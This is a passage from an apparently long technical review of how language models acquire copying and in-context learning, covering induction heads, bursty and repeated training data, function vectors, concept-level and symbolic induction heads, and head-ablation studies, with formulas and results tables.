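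Models can get better at retrieving words from a prompt without getting better at choosing which words to retrieve. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia models and OLMo 3, a newer open model, at many training checkpoints by giving them a list of ten words and asking for three very different ones. With training, the models gave more probability to words from the list, which is consistent with better recall. But both early and late in training, the ten most varied sets of three received a little under a tenth of the probability given to all 120 possible sets, compared with the 8% they would get from an even spread. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so they may not have understood the request.

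### Why a measure near its ceiling cannot explain later gains

Few-shot translation develops quite differently from plain copying. Niu and colleagues gave Pythia models pairs such as "cat" and "Katze", then a new English word whose translation was not in the prompt. Accuracy kept rising well into the later part of training, rather than jumping between steps 512 and 1,000. It also rose with model size, smoothly enough that the researchers could fit a curve to the models' best results. In a still harder task, the models were told to suppose that two countries had swapped capitals, and had to give the new capital of one of them. Progress on this task was much more erratic.

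The researchers looked inside the 12-billion-parameter model for something that developed the same way for all their tasks. They split the decoder's matrix into 5,120 directions and measured how strongly each one favoured the right answer. On every task they tested, the strongest direction peaked at around step 1,000, and the number of strong directions peaked at around step 20,000. They suggest that this pattern reflects a general development of in-context learning, but because it is the same for every task, it cannot explain why the model learns to copy so much earlier than it learns to translate.

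Plain copying cannot explain the later progress in translation either. Suppose that between two checkpoints a model's accuracy on translation rises from 20% to 60%, while its accuracy on plain copying stays at 99.5%. The ability that the copying test measures has not changed, so something else must have produced the extra 40 points. The same reasoning applies to model size, because models with 410 million parameters or more have almost no room to improve on the plain copying test. With 1,000 prompts, a score of 99% has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so even the order of these models is partly due to chance.

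This argument does not settle whether translation needs copying. A model may have to copy well before it can learn from examples at all, and then improve for other reasons. Comparing only models that already copy well could not reveal this requirement. Copying heads may also become more useful without getting better at copying. If earlier layers represent the meaning of words more accurately, an unchanged head could find more relevant examples.

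A model that scores perfectly on an easy test can still get better at copying. Accuracy with a one-token prefix rises from 69% to 82% between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, and the test used by Lv and colleagues detected improvement long after the token-loss difference had stopped growing. Harder tests of this kind might predict few-shot learning better, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Accuracy with ten-token insertions was lower at 12 billion parameters than at 2.8 billion, while translation improved steadily with size.

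Comparing models of the same size and amount of training would be fairer, as long as none of them had mastered the copying test. Baherwani and colleagues used ten runs per size, which would suit this comparison well. The main difficulty is that these models have at most 410 million parameters, so they may be too weak at tasks such as translation for any difference to show.

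## What in the training data produces copying and in-context learning

Copying and in-context learning might improve together because both help a model predict the same kinds of text. Suppose a reference site contains the entries "France. Capital: Paris. Currency: euro." and "Japan. Capital: Tokyo. Currency: yen." Copying from the first entry helps the model predict the words "Capital" and "Currency" in the second, but predicting "Tokyo" and "yen" takes more than copying. Training on many such pages would improve both skills even if neither depended on the other. Their similar timing would then be weak evidence that copying produces in-context learning.

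### Bursty data and exact copies

Words in natural text tend to cluster. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) illustrates this with the word "burstiness", which occurs several times there and not at all in most other texts. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested whether such clustering leads to in-context learning. They trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight images with labels, then a ninth image for the model to label. In the bursty sequences, the character in the ninth image had already appeared three times, and so had one other character, to stop the model from repeating the most common label.

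Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorize the labels or look them up in the sequence. To test for lookup, the researchers used new characters with arbitrary labels. The models learned to look up labels only when the training data was bursty and contained many different characters. Giving a character several possible labels, or more varied drawings, also helped. These changes made memorizing harder, and the models memorized less. When character frequencies were about as uneven as word frequencies in natural language, a single model could memorize the labels of common characters and still look up the labels of new ones. Recurrent networks, an older design, never learned lookup from the same data.

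In this task the right label is always in the sequence, so what Chan and colleagues call in-context learning is a form of matching and copying in which the model matches different drawings of one character instead of identical tokens. Their results provide considerable evidence about which data produces this fuzzy matching, but they cannot show whether tasks such as naming capitals need the same data.

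Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities*, used much the same setup but replaced the three earlier drawings with exact copies of the ninth image. Models trained this way became better at labelling new characters from context and kept the ability for longer, whereas models trained on different drawings tended to lose it as training went on. A single exact copy was enough. On two collections of photographs and one of textures, models learned in context only when the bursty sequences included exact copies.

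Their explanation is that the two parts of the mechanism are hard to learn separately. One part passes information from an image to its label, the other finds the matching image, and neither is useful without the other. Exact copies make the matching almost trivial, so learning to pass the information becomes useful. In a small model with one head per layer, a previous-token head formed only when the training data had exact copies. Even then, the model eventually lost the ability to learn from context, so exact copies delay this loss but don't always prevent it.

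Exact copies and the varied drawings described earlier both favour lookup, because an exact copy within one sequence makes a label easier to look up and varied drawings across the whole training set make labels harder to memorize. Bratulić and colleagues also found that swapping the labels of the ninth character in 20% of sequences produced in-context learning with only 200 characters, where it did not otherwise appear. They counted many exact repeats in Wikipedia and two collections of web text, and suggest that these repeats are why in-context learning is so stable in language models. That is plausible, but their training experiments used images and brain recordings, not text.

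### When induction heads form in language models

Aoyama and colleagues studied ordinary language modelling. They trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of English web text and varied two settings, the number of sequences in each weight update (the batch size, $B$) and the number of tokens in each sequence (the context size, $C$). They took the point where the highest prefix-matching score begins to rise as the time when induction heads emerge. The number of updates before that point was approximately

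$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts that its induction heads begin to form after about 400 updates, or a little over 0.8 billion tokens. This fits well with the finding that the largest Pythia model learned to copy between steps 512 and 1,000, since attention has to start changing before the model gets answers right. With larger batches or longer contexts, the heads begin to form after fewer updates but more tokens. Doubling the batch size, for example, cuts the updates by 23% and raises the tokens by 55%.

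The researchers fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters and report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This correlation overstates the formula's accuracy. The number of tokens equals $U \times B \times C$, and $B$ and $C$ vary so widely that even a poor guess at $U$ would give a high correlation. A fairer test is to fit the formula to four-fifths of the models and predict the rest. In that test, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in timing, which is still impressive for a formula that uses only two settings, both known before training starts.

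Model size did not improve the prediction. Larger models did learn to complete repeats sooner in the runs of Baherwani and colleagues, but those runs included models as small as 14 million parameters. Size may therefore matter mainly below the range that Aoyama and colleagues covered.

Batch and context size don't explain which features of the text matter, so Aoyama and colleagues defined two quantities to find out. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

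They then trained 60 models on artificial text that followed the word-pair statistics of English but had different values of frequency $f$ and reliability $r$. Induction heads formed above a boundary at roughly

$$r = 0.156\,f^{-0.378}$$

The boundary for forming induction heads is at a reliability of about 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1, and about 0.89 when the frequency is 0.01. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, but text with the two values reversed did not, although 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both. The amount of repetition is therefore less important than how reliably copying predicts the next token when a token recurs.

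Repetition alone was also not enough to produce prefix matching. In a further experiment, the researchers generated text in which each token was independent of the one before, apart from the imposed repeats. Prefix-matching scores stayed low even at the highest rates of repetition, although other measures showed some partial copying. Near the boundary, heads formed only in text that also had both a few very common words among many rare ones and groups of words that occur in similar places. Such groups are presumably also useful for learning that, say, a city name belongs after "Capital:". Because they also helped copying heads form, this is a small piece of evidence that copying and the learning of more abstract patterns share a cause.

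### Why longer contexts can speed up or delay copying

In the formula above, longer contexts bring induction heads after fewer updates. Muşat and colleagues proved the opposite for a simpler case. Their model reads $N$ pairs of items and labels, then an item from one of the pairs, and has to give its label. All the items and labels are random vectors, so the model cannot memorize them. The time until an induction head emerges is

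$$t = \Theta(N^2)$$

which means that for large $N$, doubling the number of pairs makes training take about four times as long.

The reason is that an untrained model spreads its attention evenly. The right label makes up only about $1/N$ of what the second layer retrieves, and the first layer's record of which item goes with which label is also diluted by a factor of about $N$. The two effects multiply, so the training signal for the second layer to find the right label is proportional to $1/N^2$.

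The proof covers a two-layer, attention-only transformer whose weights all start at zero and which trains on the whole distribution of possible sequences at once. It also assumes that the vectors are all at right angles, that the question always concerns the last pair, and that only the three parameters that make up an induction head can change. The last assumption is fairly mild, because the researchers proved that, under somewhat different assumptions, only 19 parameters ever change in this kind of model, and in experiments the induction head developed almost identically whether or not the other 16 could change.

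These results are compatible because a longer context has different effects in the two settings. In the proof, every sequence contains exactly one useful pair, so lengthening it only adds distractors. In real text, a longer sequence gives the model more tokens to learn from in each update and contains more repeats. Aoyama and colleagues think these benefits outweigh the added difficulty at first but level off as the context grows, after which longer contexts might delay induction heads in language models too. They saw hints of this at their largest context sizes but did not establish the cause.

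*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) links this theory to burstiness. In its toy model, learning stalls at first for a time roughly proportional to $T/B$, where $T$ is the sequence length and $B$ is now the number of times the relevant token occurs. Four occurrences among 512 tokens should therefore delay learning about as much as one among 128. The delay in a small transformer also depended on this ratio, though less steeply. Bursty text may thus help a model learn to copy from a long context about as quickly as from a shorter one.

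### Phrases that share a template

Text contains many patterns that copying cannot complete. A report that mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" may later say "infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases end in a year, but copying the first year would get the second one wrong. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen et al., 2024) calls such pairs of phrases parallel structures and argues that they are a major source of in-context learning.

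To find them automatically, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on an earlier phrase and checked whether this helped it predict the end of a later one. If $x$ is the last token of the later phrase, $c$ is the few tokens before it, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the model's weights before and after the step, the strength of the pair is

$$S = \log p_{\theta'}(x \mid c) - \log p_{\theta}(x \mid c)$$

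Training used batches of 128 earlier phrases to save computation. The strongest pairs included exact repeats, similar grammatical constructions, and facts of the same type, such as basketball players followed by their positions. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

The researchers then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and continued training four GPT-2 models on the altered text. In one version, they kept exact repeats by leaving alone any pair that ended in the same two tokens. As a control, they replaced an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives accuracy on nine few-shot tasks, in percentage points above random guessing.

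| Model size | Clean text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures replaced | Parallel structures replaced, exact repeats kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 22.4 | 17.3 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| 345M | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| 744M | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 | 28.6 |
| 1.6B | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 | 31.8 |

Averaged over the four models, disrupting parallel structures reduced accuracy by 51%, or by 38% if exact repeats were left in place. Replacing random tokens reduced it by only 1.5%. After fine-tuning on each task, the models did about as well as the controls, so they had probably not lost the knowledge the tasks require.

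Patterns other than exact repeats therefore matter a lot for few-shot learning, at least in models of this size. With repeats kept, the loss shrinks from 67% in the smallest model to 18% in the largest. The experiment doesn't measure how much repeats matter, because no version removed only the repeats. Comparing the last two columns gives at best a rough idea, since keeping the repeats meant disrupting weaker parallel structures to reach the same number of tokens.

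Accuracy on a copying task fell by 82% even though the exact repeats were still there. The induction heads may still have worked, but the researchers did not measure them. The task presents examples such as "hi apple" followed by "hi apple", so a model has to infer from the examples that it should copy. It could fail to infer this and still be able to repeat a string.

The models could already learn in context. Besides removing a source of learning, the random tokens taught them that patterns in a text do not continue. The researchers chose this method partly to make the models unlearn what they knew. A model trained from scratch without parallel structures might still learn from examples in some other way.

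### In-context learning from DNA

Training on DNA can also produce in-context learning. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested Evo 2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA. They wrote 100 rules that turn one eight-bit string into another, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit, and encoded the bits as randomly chosen DNA letters. Each prompt gave up to 128 examples of a rule and then a string that was not among them.

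Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the Evo 2 models with 7 and 40 billion parameters were right more than 40% of the time, compared with nearly 35% for Qwen3-14B, a language model that received the same problems encoded as digits. Always giving the most common output in the examples did worse than either and did not improve with more examples. Evo 2 also had some success at flipping every bit, a task where the right answer is never the output of an earlier example. The largest model got this right in five of only eight trials.

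The comparison with Qwen3 means little, because the prompts left out the arrows and line breaks that language models usually see between examples. Breslow and colleagues present their results only as proof that Evo 2 can learn in context, which rules out any theory on which the ability requires human language. The ability could still have the same cause in both kinds of data, because DNA is also full of repeats and recurring motifs. The researchers accept that language and DNA may share the properties that matter. They did not vary the training data or look for induction heads, so the study cannot identify those properties or show what role copying plays.

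### What a shared cause would imply

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* comes closest to showing that the same text drives both abilities. The researchers estimated how much each training sample contributes to an induction head's development. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, and included XML, LaTeX, code and strings of nonsense. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, deleting influential samples, up to a tenth of the total, delayed the heads' development, and duplicating them sped it up. Deleting or duplicating random samples made little difference. In-context learning, measured by how much loss falls over a text, changed in step with the heads. The researchers call this "direct causal evidence" that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, though they allow that hidden confounders are possible.

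The experiment shows that the choice of text affects both induction heads and in-context learning. Repetitive text might strengthen induction heads, which then improve in-context learning, or it might improve each separately. Either explanation would fit this result. The measure of in-context learning also counts copying itself, so some of the agreement between the two was to be expected.

Telling these explanations apart requires weakening copying itself, the kind of intervention Şahin and colleagues call for. One way to do this is to remove repeated tokens from the training loss. The reverse test is to strengthen copying by adding synthetic passages for the model to copy.

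A shared cause would fit the predictive reading of the claim quite well. Copying scores could predict how well a model learns in context, even if copying doesn't cause that learning, provided the model's training text had the usual mix of repeats and looser patterns. The prediction could fail for a model trained on an unusual mix, such as a corpus full of duplicated strings.

A shared cause would greatly weaken the argument from timing, but it would not refute the developmental reading. Training on the same text could favor both abilities while copying also made in-context learning easier to learn. The image experiments offer some support for this, because training on exact copies helped models label new characters whose examples were not exact copies. That is a step from literal to fuzzy matching, although the answers were still in the context.

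This barely affects the working reading, which concerns what a model does after training. Even if a model acquired its copying heads and its few-shot ability for the same reason, it might use those heads whenever it learns from examples, or it could equally use other heads for a task such as naming a capital.

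## Attention heads that carry a meaning or a task

When a prompt gives two countries with their capitals and then names Egypt, information about the shared relation must reach the end of the prompt for the model to answer "Cairo". Only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, so some of them must carry that relation, or something that stands in for it, forward from the examples. Researchers have found heads that appear to do this, as well as heads that copy a word's meaning instead of its tokens and heads that continue a pattern of roles. These heads could be alternatives to prefix matching or more general forms of it, depending partly on how prefix matching is defined.

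### A vector that stands for a task

Todd and colleagues looked for heads whose output could make a model perform a task. They gave the model many prompts that demonstrated one task $t$, such as naming capitals, and recorded what every head wrote at the last token. For each head $h$, they averaged these outputs over the set of prompts $P_t$:

$$\bar{a}_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

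Averaging a head's output across prompts removes what is specific to any one of them. If a head copies "Athens" in one prompt and "Lima" in another, its average output will favour neither city much, though it may still favour capitals in general.

They then scrambled the answers in the examples, so that Greece might go with Beijing and China with Athens, and ran the model again while replacing one head's output with its average from the proper prompts. Let $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ be the probability of the right answer $y$ after a scrambled prompt $\tilde{p}$. The head's effect on that prompt is

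$$E_h(\tilde{p}) = f\big(\tilde{p} \mid a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}\big)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

The function-vector score is the mean of $E_h$ over each task's scrambled prompts, averaged over all tasks. Todd and colleagues call this score the average indirect effect.

Suppose that a model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10 after a scrambled prompt, and that inserting a head's average output raises this to 0.16, an effect of 0.06. If the effect on a second capitals prompt is 0.02, the head averages 0.04 on capitals. If it averages 0.02 on antonyms, and these are the only two tasks, its score is 0.03. The highest score of any head in GPT-J was about 0.053. The answers in a scrambled prompt are still capitals, so a head that conveys only the type of answer should score close to zero.

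A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used ten of the 448 heads and added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows accuracy on the six tasks from the earlier test with shuffled answers, again counting only questions the model could answer after proper examples.

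| | Scrambled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with the average of the whole residual stream | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J with the function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When a prompt gave a word followed by "means", GPT-J completed it with an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. However, the vectors for synonyms, sentiment and athletes' sports had little effect in GPT-J without examples.

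The vector seems to do more than make a certain type of word more likely. Passing the capitals vector directly through the decoder does give "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" as the top tokens. But when Todd and colleagues built a new vector that favoured the same 100 top tokens to the same degree, accuracy without examples fell from 83% to 58% on capitals, and from 48% to 5% on antonyms. The antonym vector also can't work by shifting every word by a fixed amount towards its opposite, because applying the shift twice would have to take "hot" to "cold" and back again, which is possible only if the shift is zero. The vector also stops working if it is added in the late layers. It seems to set off a computation that later layers carry out, which for capitals presumably includes retrieving the city from the weights.

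Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result with a simpler method. They gave a model the examples followed by a dummy question, and stored the whole residual-stream vector at the last token. They then gave the model the real question without examples, and replaced its own vector at the same layer with the stored one. The dummy question ensured that the stored vector contained nothing about the real question. Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, whereas without the vector they reached only 10–20%.

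In a second test, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of one task while inserting the vector for another. When the examples paired lists with their last item and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. When the examples used the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the model relies on the vector once the vector has formed, at least for simple tasks with one-token answers.

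Neither method explains how the vector forms. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples. Matching and copying could still help build it. The top ten heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, and three of them also have fairly high prefix-matching scores (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56). Others in the ten attend this way on worked examples but not on repeated random tokens.

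### Copying a word's meaning

A model's tokenizer may split "waxwing" into three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing", which an ordinary induction head copies one at a time. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy the whole word at once. Their test prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same string followed by "w". They recorded each head's output just before the second "w" and inserted it into a prompt with no earlier "waxwing". If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head had apparently carried more than the next token. They also scored heads for ordinary copying by replacing the word with random tokens and measuring the probability of the next token.

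The two scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated in all four models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Token-level heads attended to the token they were about to copy, while concept-level heads attended to the last token of the word, where earlier research suggests that models store its meaning. Single heads had tiny effects. The top concept-level head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the next head. Such scores are useful for ranking heads, but showing that these heads matter requires removing them.

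For that test, the prompt listed ten numbered words and then the first nine English translations, and the model had to supply the tenth. Other versions asked for synonyms, antonyms or an exact copy, either of English words or of nonsense made from random tokens. Feucht and colleagues removed the top-ranked heads by replacing their outputs with average values. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept-level heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on nonsense. Without its token-level heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy English words after either removal, since either the meaning or the tokens are enough for that.

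With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b turned a short Python loop into an equivalent single line. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient might read "canary" as "parrot". These are a few chosen examples, and 32 was the number of heads whose removal showed the effect without stopping the models from copying altogether. Still, a model with only one way of copying would be more likely to make errors unrelated to the meaning.

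The separation was less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept-level heads also made nonsense copying worse. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token-level heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation but suggested that the two kinds of copying may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. Much of the research on copying uses Pythia, so that research may overstate how heavily larger or longer-trained models depend on token-level heads for such tasks.

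Feucht and colleagues also used translation to compare concept-level heads with function-vector heads. They inserted the outputs of 80 concept-level heads from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". When they inserted the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Concept-level heads therefore seem to carry the meaning of the word to write, and function-vector heads the language to write it in.

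This division of labour held better for some languages than for others. Function-vector heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt did not make the model answer in Italian. Function-vector heads worked best for the languages where concept-level heads worked worst. The two groups of heads overlap a little, and in each of the two Llama models the same head ranks first in both groups.

### Continuing a pattern of roles

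The following prompt has an answer that is neither a repeated continuation nor a matter of meaning. It comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*:

> iac ^ ilege ^ iac
> ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
> ks ^ ixe ^

The answer is "ks", because the first and third items are always the same. Yang and colleagues call this the ABA rule and contrast it with ABB, in which the third item repeats the second. The task is extractive, but "ks" and "ixe" have not occurred before, so a head that looks for an earlier copy of either will find nothing. Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time after two examples. Yang and colleagues propose that it works in three stages:

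1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, attend from the third item of each example to the identical item before it. They write down that item's place in the example and not the item itself, so "iac" and "ptest" both get the same label, A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the third items of the examples. They pick up the label A and so predict that an A comes next.
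3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the item labelled A in the unfinished line, which is "ks", and copy it.

To test whether a head carries a label or a token, researchers used pairs of prompts with different rules but the same answer, "ks". One prompt follows ABA and ends in "ks ixe", and the other follows ABB and ends in "ixe ks". They inserted a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the token "ks", the answer should stay the same. If it carries the label B, the model should repeat the second item and answer "ixe". A fairly small set of heads in the middle layers produced this switch. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas removing heads at random did so only after almost all of them were gone.

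The heads' outputs also contain some information about the particular tokens, so the labels are not perfectly abstract. But a classifier that learned to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on different tokens. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in eight other models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. They also found them on letter-string analogies and on verbal analogies with synonyms and antonyms. Four GPT-2 models did badly on the ABA and ABB task and lacked clear symbol abstraction heads.

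The researchers then compared symbolic induction heads with ordinary induction heads and function-vector heads. Across the heads of Llama-3.1 70B, the symbolic score correlated only weakly with the prefix-matching score (0.11) but strongly with the function-vector score (0.86). They concluded that symbolic induction heads are a separate set from ordinary induction heads but are essentially the same as function-vector heads.

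The low correlation is strong evidence that the two scores measure different things, though it does not rule out a few heads that do both. The high correlation is less surprising, because both scores come from inserting a head's output at the end of a prompt and measuring how the answer changes. At least in the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues also calculated the function-vector score on the ABA and ABB tasks themselves. The result shows that the heads that carry the task in these prompts carry it as a label for the next item, but not that function-vector heads use such labels when they translate or name capitals.

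Later work supports a close link on this kind of task. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families as the number of examples grew. The circuit was already working before the models became accurate, and the contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. With no examples, a function vector largely replaced the middle stage and raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

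### How task circuits form in small models

Large models are hard to follow through training in this much detail, so Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a two-layer attention model with a small classifier on top to solve a problem that requires inferring a rule. There are 64 classes of item and three tasks, each of which assigns its own label to every class. A prompt gives four items with their labels under one task, then a new item to label. The new item's class is never among the examples, so the model cannot look up its label in the prompt. It has to work out which task the examples come from and then recall the label from its weights, much as in the capitals prompt.

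With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps:

| Stage | What the model uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new item only | 30–40% |
| 2 | The new item and the labels in the examples | about 75% |
| 3 | The new item and the pairing of items with labels | 100% |

In the first stage, the model knows the three possible labels for the item but has no way to choose between them. In the second, it looks at which labels occur in the examples but ignores which items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues worked out why this helps in a simplified version with two tasks, $K$ classes and no repeated labels. The model has two candidate labels for the new item. If one of them already belongs to an example, it cannot be the answer. With four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and the model otherwise guesses, so its expected accuracy is

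$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

This is 79% for eight classes and 56% for 32 classes. Models restricted to the second-stage circuit matched the predictions almost exactly. Here the model uses the labels in the prompt to rule out answers, which is the opposite of copying them.

A model at this stage performs about as well when the labels are shuffled among the examples. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar circuits explain why large language models often answer correctly despite scrambled examples, as GPT-J did on 39.1% of the questions above. Their explanation is plausible, but identifying the type of word to write could also be enough to produce these correct answers.

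In the third stage, the first layer joins each item to its label, and the second layer gathers these pairs at the new item. A previous-token head does the first step in an induction circuit too. In the second step, an induction head retrieves one label from one match, whereas this circuit combines all the examples. This model learned the shared first step without ever having a matching item to copy from, so training on copying was not necessary for it. The experiment therefore does not support Minegishi and colleagues' inference that even a simple copying task contributes to this kind of learning.

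It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models. With two heads per layer, the steps in accuracy blurred together, although the attention patterns still changed abruptly. In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, attention from labels to the preceding text was highest in early layers, and attention from the question to the labels was higher in middle or later layers. That order fits the third-stage circuit, but the test averaged attention over all heads in a layer and removed none of them. It also used sentiment classification, where a model can often answer correctly by copying a label.

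Small models can also solve the ABA and ABB task by a method that large ones apparently do not use. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models from scratch on prompts with one complete example. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction heads. Instead, they kept the two items of the unfinished line in separate parts of the residual stream and rotated the one required by the rule into the part that determines the output. Symbolic induction heads may not have developed because there was only one example, and so nothing to combine. Yang and colleagues consider such combining the main function of these heads.

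Li and Webb found that varied training data mattered more than architecture. To measure whether a model used abstract roles, they swapped its internal representation of A for that of B and counted how often its answer changed to the one the other rule would give. With two rules and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models could do the task, but their answers changed only 5% of the time. This rose to 95% with ten rules, and to nearly 100% with two rules and at least 500 tokens. Even feedforward networks with no attention showed the same signs of using roles, so success on such a task is not evidence of any particular kind of head.

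### Two definitions of prefix matching

Prefix matching, narrowly defined, means finding an earlier copy of the latest token or tokens. A broader definition also includes finding an earlier place that resembles the present one in meaning or role. Olsson and colleagues had something like the broader definition in mind when they proposed fuzzy induction heads. There is a reasonable case for it, since all these heads compare a query with keys and take information from the best matches, and they may differ mainly in which features they compare. Some heads do more than one kind of matching, and Feucht and colleagues found that some concept-level heads in OLMo-2-7b had copied single tokens earlier in training.

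The broad definition would cover much more of in-context learning, but the prefix-matching score would no longer measure it. The score uses random tokens, which have no useful meaning, so a head that matches words with their translations may score close to zero. A head can also match by category and still score highly, as Olsson and colleagues' pattern-matching head did. Findings about when high-scoring heads form, or how many a model has, therefore apply only to the narrow definition unless someone shows that they also hold for broader kinds of matching.

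The broad claim may also be impossible to falsify. Every attention head compares queries with keys, so almost any use of the prompt counts as a match if the researcher can decide afterwards which feature was matched. Feucht et al. and Yang et al. largely avoid this problem because their tests specify in advance where a head should attend and how the answer should change if the head carries a meaning or a role.

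Stretching "matching" also leaves "copying" to deal with, and the two do not always stretch together:

| Task | What could identify the right place | What the heads bring over |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens | The same token | The next token |
| Numbered translation list | The same list number | A word's meaning |
| ABA and ABB patterns | The same role | A label, then the token with that label |
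| Capitals | The same place in the question-and-answer format | Something the answers have in common |

In the translation list, a head could find the word by matching the number literally, so only the copying needs to involve meaning. With ABA patterns, the match depends on roles, but the last step copies an ordinary token. The capitals prompt is the hardest to describe as matching and copying. Heads that attend to "Athens" and "Beijing" may well have matched on role, but they contribute neither those words nor their meanings to the answer. If "copying" were broadened to include copying the relation, "matching and copying" would mean little more than "attention".

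The narrow definition is therefore better for testing whether copying explains in-context learning, with matching on meaning or role treated as separate hypotheses. The choice of definition can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same experiment. If few-shot accuracy depends on function-vector heads and hardly at all on heads that match random tokens, that is evidence against the narrow claim, but a supporter of the broad claim could count it as evidence in favor.

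## What happens when copying heads are switched off

If a trained model relies on copying heads to learn from examples, removing them should ruin its few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues removed heads only from small models and measured only the loss. Later researchers used much larger models and measured task accuracy. They usually call a head an "induction head" if its prefix-matching score is among the highest in its model, whether or not anyone has checked that it copies.

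### Removing the best matchers

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimated the importance of each of the 4,608 attention heads in Meta's OPT-66B by measuring how sensitive the loss on 14 language tasks was to the head's output. They then removed heads, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. The important heads tended to have higher prefix-matching scores, especially when the prompt contained worked examples.

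Bansal and colleagues took this as evidence that induction heads do more than copy literally. But they did not remove the induction heads as a group, so the overlap does not show that the model needs them. The model may even be able to do without many of them, since the total of all the heads' prefix-matching scores began to fall steeply after about 40% of heads were removed, well before accuracy did. This is weak evidence, because the strongest matchers may have survived.

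Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, directly tested the effect of switching off copying heads in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by replacing each head's output with its average over unrelated English text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

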